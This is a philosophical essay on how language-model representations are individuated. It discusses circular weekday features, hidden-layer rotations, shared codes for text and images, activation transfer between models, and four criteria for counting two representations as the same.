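The circle also makes some tasks harder. Suppose the bins go out on Mondays and Thursdays, and a unit in the next layer needs to switch on for only those days. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is high enough. With separate codes, it can do this by giving weight only to the first and fourth numbers. On the circle, the unit draws a straight line across the plane and switches on for every day on one side of it. Those days are always consecutive, so a single unit that switches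 on for Monday and Thursday must also switch on for Tuesday and Wednesday, or else for Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

The two systems also differ in what the points between days could represent. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday on the circle could stand for midnight. The point halfway between their separate codes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), could more naturally stand for being unsure which of the two days it is. But whether these vectors stand for anything depends on how the network produces and uses them.

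### How real models represent weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for representations that need more than one dimension. They took directions found by the same kind of method that produced the Golden Gate Bridge direction and grouped those that pointed in similar ways. A group counted as irreducible if rotating and shifting it could not split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked in the top 28 for irreducibility, and each formed a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

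To see whether models use these circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. The researchers then moved the starting day's vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

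GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, when guessing would give about 7. It has the circle but can't use it for this task, so in Mallory's terms it may have the analogue arrangement without the structural representation.

A model can also contain a circle but get the right answers by other means. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama reasons about days and months with base-10 addition. With this method, finding the month five months after October means adding 10 + 5 = 15 and then converting 15 to March. If that is how Llama works, it doesn't use the circle to add, though the circle could still help to identify the month at the start or the end.

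Other studies report curved representations that affect output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes colours arranged on a curved surface, with hue forming a circle, and reports that models' answers about colours and temperatures changed smoothly as researchers moved the representations along such surfaces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which covers only numerical tasks, found that treating concepts as straight lines was often inadequate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along the weekday circle correlated strongly with distances in the model's behaviour.

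In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. They moved the weekday vector in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. When they moved it in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The output changed smoothly only when they moved the vector in a late layer, where the earlier steering study had intervened.

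If the circle were continuous, the space between Monday and Tuesday might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

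They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour it predicted. Moving Wednesday's vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. The vector usually stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre.

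These results are good evidence that the model treats the weekdays as seven states, though Gupta and colleagues note that part of the clicking comes from the model's tendency to output the names of days. The circle still keeps the days in order, so the model's format falls between the two formats in the invented example. It has the circle's graded distances but few if any usable values between the days. The finding may not extend to colour or temperature, which vary continuously, unlike the names of days.

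### Rotating a hidden layer

In the weekday example, two sets of vectors differ in what later operations can do with them. Two sets of vectors can also contain different numbers without this making any difference. Take a network that only multiplies and adds. Its first layer turns an input x into a hidden vector h, and its second layer turns h into an output y:

- h = Wx
- y = Vh

Now build a second network that rotates the hidden vector by R and undoes the rotation in the next layer:

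- h′ = RWx
- y = VR⁻¹h′

Since R⁻¹ cancels R, the output is VWx in both networks, whatever the input.

Suppose the first network's hidden vector is (1, 0) when a lamp is on and (0, 1) when it is off, and its next layer outputs the first number, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives the second network's vectors, (0.71, 0.71) for on and (−0.71, 0.71) for off. The second network's next layer multiplies both numbers by 0.71 and adds the results. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for on and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for off, the same outputs as the first network.

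Raw vectors individuate representations too finely. If we counted representations by them, the two networks would represent the lit lamp differently, and the second unit would count as distinguishing on from off in the first network but not in the second, where it is 0.71 either way. Yet no input could reveal this difference, and nothing later in either network depends on it. The test that Engels and colleagues use for irreducible features allows for this by considering every possible rotation. Rotating all the vectors together also leaves their dot products unchanged, so an operation that compares them by dot product would give the same results.

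Most networks contain steps that limit which rotations leave the output unchanged. One common step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If the second network applies ReLU to its hidden vector, (0.71, 0.71) stays the same, but (−0.71, 0.71) becomes (0, 0.71). Undoing the rotation then gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), and the network outputs 0.5 for a lamp that is off. The first network outputs 0 with or without ReLU, because its hidden vectors contain no negative numbers.

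With ReLU on every unit, the only changes of this kind that are safe for every input are reordering the units and multiplying a unit's values by a positive number that the next layer divides out. A network with ReLU therefore depends on the values of individual units in a way that the purely linear network doesn't. The next operation determines whether two sets of vectors differ in a way that matters, as we would expect from Mallory's distinction.

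### The same fact from text, pictures and other languages

The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to pictures as well as text, and Paperno notes that the text needn't be in English. If the direction is about the bridge, the same vehicle represents it whether the input is a French sentence or a photograph. Paperno also cites Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who found that in models that accept both text and images, the vectors for pieces of an image become readable as words in the middle-to-late layers.

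This is evidence that the model converts different input formats into a shared internal one. It can't show that content stays the same when the internal format changes, because once the direction is active there is only one internal vehicle.

Song, Paperno and Gatt examined in more detail where text and pictures come together. They ran a model on two scenes in which a pair of objects had swapped places. They then transplanted vectors from one run into the other, traced the effect to the objects' names in the question, and counted how often the answer flipped.

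| Vectors transplanted | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| Only the objects and a strip of the image | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| All mentions of the objects in a text description | 17.7% | 24.3% | 13.7% |

In a picture, much of the evidence about position seems to lie outside the area that shows the objects, so the model initially processes pictures and descriptions differently. But the editing experiments showed that, at a later stage, the objects' names in the question carry position codes in both cases. A stricter test of whether pictures and descriptions share these codes would be to take the code for "left" from a run with a picture and insert it into a run with a description.

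Another result suggests that LLaVA processes images and text partly through the same mechanisms. Given the same text about the layout of objects in photographs, the full model answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, while its language component alone answered 47.3%. Paperno speculates that training with images improved the representations that the model also uses for text, but the extra training could also have helped in ways unrelated to images.

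Other research suggests that models process different kinds of input separately. Paperno refers to work by Nikankin and colleagues (2025) on modality-specific circuits, which are sets of components that a model uses for one kind of input but not another. Separate circuits would also fit the finding that models recall fewer facts about a person from a picture than from a name. If two circuits reach the same answer by different operations, they may be a better test of whether format affects content than the bridge direction, because researchers could compare two vehicles inside the model.

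### Moving a state from one model to another

Two separately trained models represent the same sentence with different vectors, much as the rotated networks do, but there is no known R that converts one model's vectors into the other's. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models trained on broad data converge on a shared statistical model of the world. If they are right, it should be possible to learn a conversion.

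Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried this with four small and medium-sized models. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral read a text from left to right, while FLAN-T5's encoder, the part he studied, uses the words on both sides of each word. He identified which items lie closest to one another in trained and untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, the two trained models shared 18–30% of these neighbours, compared with 5–6% for the untrained versions.

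Two measures based on the size and shape of the vectors gave the opposite result. On one of them, the untrained pair scored about 0.81 and the trained pair about 0.01. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large numbers that dominate the trained vectors. So whether two models seem to converge can depend on how we measure similarity.

He then trained a small network to convert one model's vector for a question into another model's vector. On 20 new questions, the converted vector was closest to the right question's vector 45–50% of the time for the three pairs of left-to-right models. The conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 succeeded 5% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

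Finally, he inserted converted vectors into the receiving model while it wrote an answer, and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the question the vector came from. He ran 30 trials for each pair and compared them with trials that used the vector for a wrong question.

| Models | Right vector | Wrong vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |
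| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The one positive result amounts to 7 of 30 trials and was barely significant (p = 0.047). It comes from a small study by one author, so it shows at most that such a transfer is sometimes possible. The two failures are also informative, because conversion into Mistral's vectors had worked as well as conversion into Phi-3's but had no detectable effect on what Mistral wrote. He suggests that differences in size or training, or the choice of layer, could be responsible.

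Even the successful transfers lost much of the original question's content. When Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the vector for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. The vector for a question about a bicycle's wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. He concludes that the vehicle was transferred, but that nothing follows about its meaning.

That description is doubtful, because the conversion replaces one list of numbers with another, so the original vector never reaches the second model. If we instead identify a vehicle by what it does, the transfer preserved only part of its role. What carried over seems more like a rough topic, such as arithmetic or counting parts. This is closer to losing detail in the content than to transferring a vehicle without its content.

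### Four ways of counting representations as the same

The examples so far suggest four criteria for when two representations are the same. The first is that their vectors contain the same numbers. The second is that they have the same computational profile, meaning that their vehicles can take the same range of values and constrain one another in the same ways, ignoring differences that don't affect later operations. The third is that they have the same content, meaning that they are accurate in the same circumstances. The fourth is that they have the same causal role, meaning that they have the same causes and effects.

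Profile and causal role are easy to confuse. Within either weekday system, the vectors for Monday and Tuesday have the same profile because they belong to the same set and the same operations apply to them. But they have different causal roles because they lead to different answers.

In the table, the fact given twice is that a red circle is to the left of a blue square.

| Criterion | Separate codes and circle | Hidden vector and rotated vector | Sentence and image |
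|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector | No | No | No at first, and perhaps in part later |
| Same computational profile | No | Yes in the linear network, but not in general with ReLU | Not at first, but plausibly later |
| Same content | Yes, as far as naming a day goes | Yes | Only in part, since the image also shows sizes and distances |
| Same causal role | For questions about whole days, but not for errors or values in between | Yes in the linear network | For the question of which object is on the left |

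The answer about profile in the rotation column depends on treating the whole hidden vector as the vehicle. If we treated each unit as a vehicle, the profile would change, because the second unit has the value 0.71 for both states of the lamp. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's account supports treating the whole vector as the vehicle in the linear network, because the next layer responds only to the weighted sum of the units.

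The criteria answer different questions. An engineer who wants to copy a vector from one run of a model to another needs the same numbers. Someone who wants to know why a model confuses Monday with Tuesday more often than with Thursday should look at the profile. To find out whether a model has been told the same thing twice, we need to compare the contents, and causal role is usually the best evidence of content we can get from inside a network.

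Format, in the sense of computational profile, therefore sorts vehicles, but only coarsely. The vectors for all seven days share a format, so format doesn't tell us which day a vector stands for. Format also doesn't seem to individuate contents, because the separate codes and the circle can both represent that it is Monday.

### Does the circle say more than the codes?

Someone who thinks that format individuates contents can object that the circle also represents the order of the week. Swapping Monday and Thursday on the circle would misrepresent that order, whereas swapping their codes would produce another set of seven codes as good as the first. The circle can therefore be inaccurate in a way that the codes can't, so the two systems differ in content even if content is just accuracy conditions.

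This is a better argument than one based on how different the two formats look. It relies only on the order of the seven points and on the network using that order, so it isn't undermined by the finding that Llama's circle has few usable points between the days. But GPT-2's failure on the weekday questions and Llama's apparent use of base-10 addition show that we can't assume a network uses the order whenever we see a circle.

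The main reply is that representations used in the same way have the same content. Suppose the network with separate codes and the network with the circle both answer all 49 weekday questions correctly. The first network must also store the order of the week. Its codes are all the same distance apart, so the order must be in the weights that take it from Monday's code to Tuesday's. Scrambling those weights would make its answers about the week wrong too. Both networks represent the same week, and in both the vector for Monday results from the same word and leads to the same answers.

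How much this shows depends on how similarly the networks use their representations. Two alarms might both ring whenever Superman enters a room, one because it recognises his face and the other because it detects a cape. If someone else enters wearing a cape, only the second alarm will ring. So shared effects are good evidence of shared content only when the causes also match, and when the match holds across many tasks. Two networks that give the same answers to the 49 questions might still give different answers when asked whether Monday is nearer to Tuesday or to Thursday.

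The defender can make a narrower claim about single vectors. On the circle, the order of the week is in the vectors, while in the other network it is in the weights, so the formats differ in what the vectors represent. That seems right, and it means that format affects how a network divides content between its vectors and its weights. But the order is in the relations among all seven vectors. It doesn't follow that the circle's vector for Monday, when the network uses it to answer what day it is, represents anything different from the code (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).
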